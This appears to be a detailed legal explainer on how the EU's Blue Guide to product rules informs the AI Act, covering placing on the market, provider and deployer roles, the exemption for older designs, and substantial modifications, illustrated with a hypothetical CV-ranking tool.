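# The EU Blue Guide on product rules and the interpretation of the AI Act

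## The Blue Guide and the product law behind the AI Act

The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices must meet before they can be sold in the European Union. The current edition, the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), fills 152 pages of the EU's Official Journal. The Guide is relevant to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, because the Act takes most of its legal vocabulary from EU product law. Terms such as "placing on the market" and "conformity assessment" had been applied for decades before the Act, nearly always to physical goods, and the Guide records much of that practice.

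The Commission published the first Guide in 2000 and revised it in 2014 and 2016. The revised editions explained the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the common rules from 2008 on which most EU product safety laws now rest. The 2022 edition keeps that core. The Commission says in the preface that it revised the Guide mainly because of a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checks that national authorities carry out on products already on sale. The passages most relevant to AI cover online sales, software and modified products. An online offer counts as supply in the EU when the seller aims it at users there. A software update normally counts as maintenance, but a large enough change can turn a product into a new one, with a new legal manufacturer.

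The Commission lists some thirty laws to which the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide mainly relates, covering products from fireworks to drones. The AI Act, adopted two years later, is not on the list. However, the Commission says that the guide's definitions and its chapters on standards, conformity assessment and market surveillance may also help with other laws that use the same concepts, as the AI Act does.

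### How the New Legislative Framework works

Under the "Old Approach" to EU product law, each law contained all the technical specifications for a class of goods, and until 1986 the member states had to agree on it unanimously. In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another only if they failed to meet "essential requirements". According to the European Commission, this raised the question of why EU laws should contain anything beyond the essentials. The Council responded in 1985 with the "New Approach", under which legislators set the essential requirements and technical standards supply the rest.

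Two acts of July 2008 completed the system. Regulation 765/2008 covers the CE marking and accreditation, the official vetting of testing bodies. Decision 768/2008 is a set of model clauses (definitions, duties and procedures) that the EU institutions promised to use as systematically as possible when they write product laws. The Decision has no addressees and does not apply directly to anyone, so its concepts have legal force only where a later law refers to them or repeats them. The AI Act repeats many of them.

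Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a baby's rattle. The law on toy safety sets *essential requirements*, which describe a result, for instance that a small child must not be able to choke on a part that comes loose. *Harmonised standards*, which the European standardisation organisations draw up at the Commission's request, set out how to test for that result. For example, the tester drops the loose part into a cylinder of fixed size, and the toy fails if the part fits entirely inside. Once the Official Journal carries a reference to the standard, a rattle that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that the method satisfies the law, and will usually need an outside body to do so.

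Next, the product undergoes a *conformity assessment*. The NLF provides several procedures, ranging from the manufacturer's own production checks, for simple goods, to full quality assurance with an outside body examining the design. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the *CE marking* on the rattle and may sell it in every member state. National authorities carry out *market surveillance*, in which they inspect goods on sale and can order a dangerous one off the market. The European Commission calls all this a "quality chain" and warns that one missing or weak element puts the whole chain at risk.

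### The same chain for an AI system

A hypothetical company that sells CV-ranking software to employers across the EU is selling an AI *system*, a product with a login, a screen and a task to perform. The system contains an AI *model*, the trained component that turns a CV into a score, which the company may well have licensed from someone else. The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have their own chapter. The Council and the Parliament added that chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

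One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is through Annex III to the Act, which lists sensitive uses. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the invented company's system is covered. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, and ranking job applicants is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

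Annex I of the AI Act ties high-risk classification to existing product laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this route as having two conditions, both of which must be met. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require third-party assessment. Smart home appliances often do not meet one of these conditions and so stay outside the high-risk rules.

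A system's category under the Act depends heavily on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends for it, as described in the instructions, the promotional and sales material and the technical documentation. The provider therefore has considerable influence over the category, but not through the small print alone, because the marketing material counts too. If the CV company advertises a tool that ranks applicants, a line in the manual calling it a document organiser is unlikely to take it out of Annex III.

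On the Annex I route, whether AI is a safety component depends on the consequences of its failure as well as the provider's intention. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that merely schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added much the same distinction to the Act. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

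From here the CV company goes through the same steps as the maker of the rattle. The essential requirements for its tool are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers (the employers who use the tool), human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. Like the requirements for the rattle, they describe results. For example, the company must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, but no article sets how large a gap in scores between men and women is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such requirements into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows them gets the presumption of conformity.

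The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body, as the European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus. The company draws up its declaration, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. From then on, it answers to a market surveillance authority.

### What weight the Guide carries

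The Guide is not law. The European Commission opens it with a notice that only the text of each product law has legal force and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission also reserves the right to take a different position before the Court, so a company that follows the Guide could still lose its case.

The Blue Guide still matters a good deal. Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies the 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI systems and extends the word "product" in that regulation to include them. Officials who inspect a CV-ranking tool therefore work under a regulation that the Guide covers in a whole chapter. In paragraph 17 of its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, the European Commission also states that its guidance follows the NLF, "including the guidance provided in the ‘Blue Guide’", and that providers should read the two together.

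That paragraph applies only to its own section, which covers Annex I. CV ranking falls under Annex III, so for the invented company the case for using the Guide rests on the shared concepts and on Article 74(1), not on a direct instruction from the Commission. The guidelines will not be binding either, even when final. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), contains the same reservation in favour of the Court of Justice.

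The Commission was due to issue its guidelines on high-risk AI by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May instead (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt's calendar, *AI Act*. The software vendor Secure Privacy's guide, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for adoption. As of autumn 2026, the Commission had not announced the adoption of a final version. The May draft is slightly out of date because it quotes the pre-Omnibus definition of a safety component.

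A fair objection to relying on the Blue Guide is that it sometimes goes further than the laws it explains. For example, in its summary of the 2008 framework, the European Commission writes that an importer or distributor who modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties. The passage on repairs extends this to anyone who makes an important change, and gives a test for when the changed product counts as new. A business that neither imports nor distributes could reasonably ask where its duty comes from. The Commission answers in the opening notice that the Guide may differ from a particular law, and that the law then prevails. This is honest, but readers have to find the differences themselves. The problem is smaller for AI because the Act has its own definitions of a provider and a substantial modification, so readers need the Guide only for cases those definitions don't cover.

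### What the AI Act changed in the model

The New Legislative Framework developed around goods that can injure people. Product laws have long protected other interests too, such as the environment, but the AI Act adds fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, alongside health and safety. It also regulates a technology wherever it is used, whereas the usual product law covers one class of goods and its familiar hazards.

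The European Commission sets out in the Guide the conditions under which the New Approach is suitable, and these conditions are a good test of both changes. Legislators must be able to distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications. The products must be similar enough for common requirements to make sense, and the hazards must be suitable for standardisation.

Fundamental rights make the first of these conditions harder to meet. For the rattle, the standard turns the law's concern about choking into the size of a cylinder, and few people mind that engineers chose that size. For the CV tool, the equivalent choice is how much worse the software may score women, or applicants over fifty, before the difference counts as discrimination. A standards committee could set that number, but it would settle much of what the right means in practice, and courts tend to decide such cases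 on their facts, with room for an employer to justify a difference. The worry is that the presumption of conformity passes a question about rights to technical committees that nobody appointed to answer it.

There are several replies to this. Standards are voluntary, an authority can rebut the presumption, and EU law has a procedure for objecting to an inadequate standard. A CE marking does not protect an employer from discrimination law. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can also obtain the provider's documentation, though under the Omnibus their requests under the AI Act go through the market surveillance authority. These replies address the legal worry better than the practical one. A small company will probably build to whatever number the standard contains, and an understaffed authority will not often check whether that number is adequate.

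AI systems also fit poorly with the condition that products should be alike. A gas boiler and a recruitment tool may share a technique but little else, yet Articles 9 to 15 have to fit both. The European Parliament and Council have already addressed this in part. In the Omnibus, they moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law, to Section B, where they mostly do not apply directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that is to apply by 2 August 2028. AI in a machine can still be high-risk, but the manufacturer will meet the duties in machinery law instead. For the product laws that remain in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a duty under the AI Act may give way because the other law protects people at least as well.

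### Dates, standards and the planned reform

The high-risk rules for uses such as CV ranking were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position 16 June and the Council's decision 29 June.

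Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standardisation organisations, to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, according to a European Parliament Research briefing, they had published one harmonised standard and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, and does not explain how the CV company should test its software for bias. A standard also gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, and the briefing does not mention such a reference. For now the company, like a toymaker without the cylinder, has to devise its own test and be ready to defend it.

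The NLF may soon change, as the Commission plans a European Product Act that would revise it. The Commission has held a consultation, to which RREUSE, a network of social enterprises in reuse and repair, responded. Around June 2026, *Towards the EU Product Act*, a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, still described the act as upcoming. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported a related plan for stricter import rules, but there was no sign of an adopted proposal for the Product Act. If the new framework works as the 2008 Decision does, through the laws that copy it, the AI Act's definitions would stand until the legislature amended them. The Commission would presumably revise the Guide, however, so for a time the Guide and the AI Act could rest on different versions of the same concepts.

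## Placing on the market and who counts as the provider

A product has to comply with EU law at the moment somebody first supplies it on the EU market, which product law calls *placing on the market*. That date determines which rules apply, and the person whose name is on the product at that point is usually responsible for it. The AI Act uses the same concept for software, where both the date and the person can be harder to identify.

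### First supply

*Making available* covers any supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. *Placing on the market* is the first such supply, normally by the manufacturer or an importer. When a wholesaler later sells the product to a shop, or the shop sells it to a customer, they make it available but do not place it on the market again.

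Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, placing on the market requires a finished product and an offer or agreement, written or verbal, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. The transfer can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift, and no physical handover is needed. In one of the Guide's examples, a Dutch hospital buys a finished X-ray machine from an American manufacturer on 15 March 2019. The machine is placed on the market that day, although it only reaches customs on 5 April. In another, an EU customer orders a machine from a catalogue on 1 April, and a factory in China then builds it and ships it on 1 June. This machine is placed on the market on 1 June, because a contract for a product that does not exist yet is not enough. A manufacturer also does not place a product on the market by keeping it in stock, showing it at a trade fair or sending out a pre-production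 unit for testing.

An online offer counts as making a product available on the EU market if the seller is targeting customers in the EU. To decide this, authorities look at where the seller delivers, which languages the site uses and how customers can pay. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. Because the offer itself counts, authorities can check a product before anyone has bought it. When an EU customer buys directly from a seller outside the EU, the product is placed on the market later, once the order has gone through and the product is finished and ready to ship.

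All of this applies to each individual product, not to the product type. Suppose new rules for toasters take effect on 1 March. If the manufacturer sold a toaster to a shop in February, the shop can still sell it in April under the old rules. An identical toaster that the manufacturer first supplies in March must meet the new rules, even if the manufacturer sold others of the same model earlier.

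### Downloads and cloud services

Article 3 of the AI Act copies the first two definitions almost word for word. It replaces "product" with "AI system or a general-purpose AI model" and omits "consumption". The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the article, with the 2026 changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The third definition, *putting into service*, differs more. In the Guide it means the first use of a product by the end user, for its intended purpose. In the Act it means supplying a system directly to the deployer for first use, or using it oneself, so it depends mostly on what the supplier does. Because own use counts, a bank that builds CV-ranking software for its own recruiters and never sells it has put a high-risk system into service and is its provider, even though it has placed nothing on the market.

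The Act does not define "supply", but this causes little trouble for downloaded software. Because each customer receives a copy, the Guide's rule for online sales also applies to downloads. The developer places the copy on the market when the release is finished and the customer's order has gone through.

With a cloud service, the employer logs in to software that stays on the CV company's servers, and nothing is handed over. The Guide fits this case slightly awkwardly. The European Commission excludes intellectual property rights, in a footnote, from the rights whose transfer counts, so a software licence alone would not be enough. But hire does count, and a subscription is quite like hire, since the customer pays to use something that still belongs to the owner.

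The wording of the Act gives a better argument that hosted systems count as supplied. Its definition requires supply "for distribution or use" and does not mention a transfer. Its definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have, which is how a company would recall a hosted service. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus also refers to providers that keep control of their systems "through a platform or a web interface". The recital concerns a ban on generating intimate images, so it is only indirect evidence, but the reference would make little sense if hosted systems never counted as supplied. A company outside the EU would gain little by arguing otherwise, because Article 2 also covers providers in other countries when people use the system's output in the EU.

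The unit-by-unit rule is harder to apply to a cloud service because it is unclear what the individual product is. If each employer's account is a separate unit, every new customer means a new placing on the market, with its own compliance date. If the software on the servers is a single product, the first subscription places it on the market and sets one compliance date for all customers. Later subscriptions then change nothing, just as renting out the same machine again is not a new placing under the Guide. The Guide's worked examples, which include a printer and a taximeter, are all physical goods, so they do not help.

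### From manufacturer to provider

The Blue Guide defines a *manufacturer* as a person or organisation that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. Both conditions must be met. The AI Act similarly defines a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Public authorities can be providers, and the definition applies even if the system is supplied free of charge.

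An *importer* brings in products from outside the EU. The Act defines an importer as a person in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name of someone established outside the EU, so the definition depends on the name as well as the origin. A *distributor* is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available.

An *authorised representative* is a person in the EU who acts for the provider under a written mandate. Most product laws let the manufacturer choose whether to have one, but Article 22 of the Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint one before making a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative checks that the paperwork exists, keeps it for the authorities and answers their questions. It must also end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act.

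The *deployer*, in our example the employer that ranks applicants, has no close equivalent among the Guide's economic operators. The nearest figure is the end user. The European Commission says that EU product legislation creates no obligations for end users, with a small exception for people who import their own boats. Employers' duties towards staff who use work equipment come from separate laws on safety at work.

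The Act had to cover the user for two reasons. First, the person using a toaster is usually the one at risk and so has every reason to be careful, but a tool that ranks CVs puts the applicant at risk, who did not choose the tool and may never see it. Second, much of the protection depends on what happens after the sale. The provider can build in a button for overriding the ranking, but only the employer can assign a competent person to use it.

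Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authority. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

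### What a high-risk provider has to do

The provider still does most of the work. Article 16 lists its duties but gives a time for only one, the conformity assessment, which must come before supply. The timing of the others comes mainly from the articles it refers to and from the Guide's general rule that the assessment, declaration, marking and technical file must be complete when the product is placed on the market. In the table, "first supply" means placing on the market or putting into service.

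| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | At first supply; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must last throughout the system's life |
| Give the provider's name and contact address | By first supply |
| Have a quality management system | From design through to monitoring after sale |
| Carry out the conformity assessment | Before first supply |
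| Draw up the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking | By first supply |
| Register the system, where the Act requires it | Before first supply |
| Meet EU accessibility requirements | By first supply |
| Keep the technical documentation, quality records and declaration | For 10 years after first supply |
| Keep automatic logs under the provider's control | For at least six months |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Immediately, once the provider has reason to think it does not comply |
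| Demonstrate compliance to an authority | On a reasoned request |

For ordinary products, the European Commission counts the ten-year period for keeping the file from the date the last item of the model is placed on the market. The same rule may apply to AI, so a company that counts from the first sale risks discarding the file too early. If it sells one version of its CV tool until 2033, it may have to keep the file until 2043.

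### Becoming the provider without developing anything

Under Article 25(1)(a), anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider and takes on all these duties, even if they did not develop it. Modifying a system can have the same effect. The Guide has long treated "own brand labellers" similarly. They take full responsibility for the conformity assessment even if someone else carried it out, and they must hold the documents that prove it.

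The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified in the Omnibus that the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. They also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but not if the system was high-risk from the start.

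Under Article 25(1)(a), the rebrander becomes the provider, with the odd qualification that this is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". On one reading, the two companies can agree that the original provider keeps the legal duties. On a narrower reading, they can only agree who does the work and who pays if something goes wrong, and the authority can still pursue the company whose name is on the product.

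The wording favours the first reading, since it refers to the obligations themselves. The second is closer to the Guide, under which a manufacturer cannot shed its responsibilities by subcontracting. It is also easier for inspectors, who would otherwise need to see a private contract to know whom to contact. We think a rebrander should plan for the second. The European Commission said in its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but there was no sign of them by the autumn.

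The other route, in Article 25(3), concerns manufacturers of regulated products. Suppose a boiler maker buys AI that controls combustion, and the AI is a high-risk safety component. The boiler maker is the AI's provider if the AI goes on sale with the boiler under the boiler maker's name, or if it goes into service under that name after the boiler has been sold, for example as a download. This matches the Guide, where the manufacturer of a finished product is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it bought. The rule is limited to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, so since the Omnibus it no longer covers machinery.

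### One CV tool, three companies

Suppose the CV company is in Toronto and first enters the EU market in March 2028, when the high-risk rules for recruitment tools will apply. It sells through an importer in Rotterdam. The importer supplies a reseller in Warsaw, which sells to employers in Poland.

The Toronto company is the provider. It completes the assessment, documentation, declaration and CE marking, registers the tool and appoints an authorised representative in the EU. The Rotterdam importer has to verify that the assessment, documentation, marking and representative are in place, and add its own name and address. The importer places the tool on the market when it supplies the first copy to Warsaw.

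The Warsaw reseller is a distributor as long as it sells the tool under the Toronto company's name. It must check that the tool has its CE marking, declaration and instructions, and that the other two companies have given their names. It does not have to test the software, but it must not sell a tool it has reason to think is non-compliant.

The reseller then decides to sell the tool under a Polish name. The software is identical, but the reseller is now the provider, so every line of the table applies to it. It needs a quality management system, its own declaration and access to the technical file. If the Guide's approach to own-brand products carries over, it can rely on the tests done in Toronto, provided they cover the exact version it sells. The Toronto company remains the provider of any copies sold under its own name.

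If a Polish employer subscribes directly on the Toronto company's website, there is no importer, because the company places the tool on the market itself. Apart from the employer, the authorised representative may then be the only person in the EU whom an authority can contact.

If the Rotterdam importer rebrands the tool before the first EU sale, the Act's wording is less clear. Article 25(1)(a) covers only systems "already placed on the market", and the importer neither developed the tool nor had it developed, as the definition of a provider requires. The Guide fills this gap by treating anyone who markets a ready-made product under their own name as its manufacturer. It would be strange if the importer could avoid a provider's obligations by rebranding before the first sale rather than after it.

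Employers can also count as providers, because Article 25(1)(a) expressly includes deployers. Many large employers put their own logo on their recruitment pages. It is debatable whether this puts the employer's name on the AI system behind the page. An employer that also gives the ranking tool its own product name runs a greater risk of being treated as the provider.

### The exemption for older designs

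Article 111(2) exempts operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply from the Act, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The bans on certain AI practices apply regardless. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines from May still give that date. The Omnibus replaced it with the date on which the high-risk rules apply, which is 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools.

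Suppose the Toronto company enters the EU market earlier. It sells its tool to an employer in Lyon on 15 November 2027 and the same version, as a separate download, to an employer in Milan on 15 January 2028.

Under the Guide's rule, the two copies are different products even though the software is the same. The Lyon copy is exempt because the company placed it on the market before the cut-off. The Milan copy has to comply in full, with a conformity assessment, a CE marking and registration.

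Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, however, if the provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same "type and model" are exempt too, as long as the design remains unchanged. The Lyon sale therefore exempts the Milan sale, and would exempt a sale in 2032. Since Article 111(2) refers to "operators", which includes deployers, the Milan employer is also exempt from its duties under Article 26. Both companies still have to obey discrimination and data protection law.

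One could object that this exemption is a loophole, because a single sale in November 2027 is enough to keep a design outside the high-risk rules for years. A free copy also counts if the company supplies it in the course of business. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to bear the full cost of compliance. The exemption also rewards companies for leaving an old design alone, which is a bad incentive if the design turns out to treat older applicants unfairly and needs a major redesign to fix.

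The concept of placing on the market still applies, so a contract for unfinished software or a demonstration at a trade fair before the cut-off would not be enough. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. There is no end date for private employers, though commercial pressure may help, since recruitment software that cannot change significantly will probably lose customers.

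The legislators' stated reason is that providers need sufficient time and clear rules for systems already on the market. That reason and the late standards justify postponing the rules, as the Omnibus did, but they are weaker grounds for exempting a sale in 2032, when the standards should have been available for years. The Guide justifies transitional periods partly by the need to sell off existing stock, but software companies have no physical stock to sell off.

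A better defence, which the legislators don't give, is that counting units makes little sense for software. Under the Guide's rule, the Lyon and Milan employers could have different legal duties while using identical versions, and nobody could say with confidence how many units of a cloud service there were. The type-and-model rule avoids both problems, but it would have avoided them equally well with an end date.

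The rule is in a recital, which explains a law but cannot override its articles. Article 111(2) refers only to systems that "have been placed on the market", and a lawyer trained on the Blue Guide would take that to mean individual units. A court could do the same, but we think this is unlikely because "system" can also mean a design and the legislators wrote the recital specifically to clarify the provision. Still, a provider that plans to sell an old design for years is relying on a recital to set aside a long-standing rule of product law.

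## Changes that turn a product into a new one

Because a product's compliance is judged when it is first supplied, most product rules no longer apply once it has reached its end user, although authorities can still order a recall if it proves dangerous. That is reasonable for a toaster, which changes little after it is sold, but software can change a lot. A company could take a cautious version of its program through the conformity assessment, sell it, and then send every customer an update that nobody has assessed. To prevent this, product law treats a product that has changed enough as a new one, which must go through the assessment again.

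### Repairs and modifications in the Blue Guide

The European Commission distinguishes repairs from modifications, so that a change such as replacing a fuse does not require a new declaration of conformity. Replacing a worn part with a similar one does not create a new product, even if the new part performs better because technology has improved, provided the result stays within the use and range of performance that the designers planned for.

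For software, the 2022 edition of the Guide has its own test. An update substantially modifies a product if:

1. it changes the product's original intended functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen, because of the update; and
3. somebody makes the changed product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

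All three conditions must hold for an updated product to count as new. For example, an update might give a washing machine a faster spin cycle that its maker never considered. If the drum can easily withstand the faster spin, the function has changed but the risk has not, so the machine is still the old product. If the faster spin can break the drum, a machine that the maker sells with the update is a new product. Machines already in people's homes are a harder case because the Commission does not explain whether sending out an update counts as supplying the machine again.

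The Commission introduces this test with a looser sentence, under which updates can count as maintenance unless compliance with the applicable requirements "may be affected". The sentence and the test do not quite match. For example, an update that removes the manufacturer's address from a device's start screen may affect compliance, so it is not maintenance, but it does not make the device more dangerous, so it does not create a new product either. This mismatch hardly matters for most goods, but it matters more for AI because the AI Act bases its definition on compliance and does not mention risk.

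Whoever makes an important change to a product must work out whether the product is now new. If it is, that person becomes the manufacturer and must carry out a full conformity assessment and sign a new declaration. They need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects the change does not affect, but they must be able to show that those aspects are unaffected. The Blue Guide is only guidance, but a similar definition becomes binding for machinery in January 2027. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes this date. It was published by CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft.

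### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a *substantial modification* in terms that resemble the Guide's but lead to different results.

| Element | Blue Guide (software updates) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the initial risk assessment foresaw | What the initial conformity assessment foresaw or planned |
| Effect of the change | Different functions, type or performance | Compliance with the high-risk requirements "is affected", or the intended purpose changes |
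| Risk | The hazard has changed or the risk has risen | Not a condition |
| Supply | Somebody supplies the changed product or puts it into service | The change comes after first supply, and no further supply is needed |
| How the elements combine | All conditions together | An unforeseen change with either effect |

The biggest difference is that the Act has no risk condition. Suppose the CV company removes a screen that explained each score to recruiters. It might be impossible to show that this leaves applicants worse off, in which case the system would not count as a new product under the Guide. It still could under the Act, because the high-risk requirements include human oversight, and recruiters who cannot see the reasons for a score are less able to overrule it.

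Much then depends on how "affected" is read. On a narrow reading, an update affects compliance only if it makes the system worse at meeting a requirement. On a broad one, any difference counts, including an improvement. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page reproduces the recital that ties the definition to product law. The recital sets the threshold at a change that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Neither has to make a system worse, so the recital supports a broader reading than the narrow one. A sensible middle position is that a change affects compliance when the old evidence no longer proves that the system complies, as when the company's test results were produced before a change of architecture.

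Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification, even if the current deployer just keeps using the changed system. This removes the doubt about updates to products that customers already have. It also suits cloud services, where the company can change the software without supplying it to a new customer.

Changes that the provider planned for do not count as substantial modifications. Article 3(23) excludes them for all systems. Article 43(4) has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after supply, under which the provider must have determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus rewrote part of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4, as a comparison of Osborne Clarke's amended text with the older version on the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows.

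As CERRE observes, providers can therefore choose how broadly to draw the first assessment. A company that plans for many changes has more to assess at the start and less to reassess later. But nobody outside the CV company checks its assessment before the sale, so it could write that it "may retrain or replace the model as needed" and claim to have foreseen any update. That claim should fail, because the recital also requires the provider to have assessed the changes, and nobody can assess a change that has no description. However, an authority would have to open the file to discover the problem.

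Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone other than the provider who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The article covers distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party, so for AI the rule clearly reaches businesses outside the supply chain. As after a rebranding, the original company stops being the provider under Article 25(2) but must help the new one. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider. The Toronto company could therefore stop being the provider of a copy in Warsaw without knowing it.

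### Four updates to the CV tool

Suppose the Toronto company's tool was assessed for ranking job applicants and has been on the EU market since 2028. The technical documentation provides for retraining every three months on new applications of the same kind. A retrained version can go into use only if its accuracy and the gap between its scores for men and women stay within fixed limits.

A *security patch* that closes a hole in the login page is maintenance under the Guide, since the tool does what it did before and the risk has fallen. Under the Act, the patch concerns a requirement, because Article 15 covers cybersecurity. It would be absurd to require a new assessment for every patch, as the broadest reading of the definition would, when the same article requires the system to stay secure throughout its life. The company can avoid the argument by listing security patches among its planned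 changes. It would have a real problem only if the patch also did something else, such as switching off the automatic logs.

*Retraining within the limits* is not a modification under either test, because the company foresaw the small shifts in performance. Article 43(4) does not quite fit this case, since it covers systems that continue to learn, which the recital describes as adapting automatically, and here engineers retrain the model four times a year. The company can rely instead on the general definition, which excludes anything "foreseen or planned". If a retrained version exceeds the limit on the gap between men and women, neither provision covers it, and the company should not release it without a new assessment. In CERRE's version of this case, the employer's HR department retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. Unless the vendor's plan allows for that, the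 employer risks becoming the provider.

The tests can give different results when the company makes an *unplanned change of the underlying model*. Suppose it replaces the licensed model with a newer one that predicts recruiters' decisions more accurately. Under the Guide, the change in performance was unforeseen, but the company still has to check whether the risk has risen. The tool is a new product if the new model treats older applicants worse, but not if careful tests show that it treats every group at least as well as before. Under the Act, the company has probably made a substantial modification and needs a new assessment even if the new model is better, because its evidence on accuracy and bias came from the old one. A company relying on the exemption for older designs would also have to check whether the design had changed significantly.

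The company has already done a large part of the new assessment, because it had to run the tests to know that the new model is fairer. If the Guide's rule on unaffected aspects carries over, the company can reuse the rest of its file. It could also specify in the first assessment which tests any replacement model must pass, though it is uncertain whether that is specific enough to count as a planned change. Requiring a new assessment therefore deters improvement less than it might seem. CERRE warns against a reading so expansive that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations, and its corporate members would certainly benefit from a milder one.

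In the last update, the *extension to monitoring staff*, the Polish employer connects the tool to its attendance records and performance reviews and uses it to score existing employees. Both tests indicate a new product, because the purpose has changed and the hazard now includes losing a job rather than only failing to get one. The employer becomes the provider of the extended tool, and the Toronto company has to cooperate.

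The outcome is less clear if the employer uploads staff records to the tool without altering it. Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and here only the use has changed. The employer has broken its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions, but it has arguably not modified the system. Under Article 25(1)(c), changing a system's intended purpose is enough to make someone a provider, but only if the system was not already high-risk. It would be odd if repurposing a low-risk tool brought heavier duties than repurposing a high-risk one, so a court might well read "change" broadly enough to cover new uses.

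A series of small updates, each harmless by itself, may also leave the employer with a tool quite unlike the one the company assessed. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such a series amounts to a substantial modification, while acknowledging the extra burden. The Act may already support this without a new mechanism, since the baseline in Article 3(23) is the *initial* assessment, not the previous version.

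### Systems that change while in use

In all these examples, somebody made a change on a particular date. AI agents, which plan their own steps and use outside tools with little human involvement, can change without such an event. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens.

The mildest change is adaptation that the provider foresaw, such as choosing tools from a documented list or using information from earlier in the same session. If the provider tested and documented this behaviour, it is part of how the system works. Continued learning goes further, because the system updates its model with data from use. This may count as a substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested it. The hardest case is unforeseen drift, where an agent combines its tools in ways the provider never thought of, or builds up a memory across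 sessions that gradually alters what it does. For example, a recruitment agent might remember which candidates managers liked and, after a year, strongly favour graduates of two universities, although nobody updated it.

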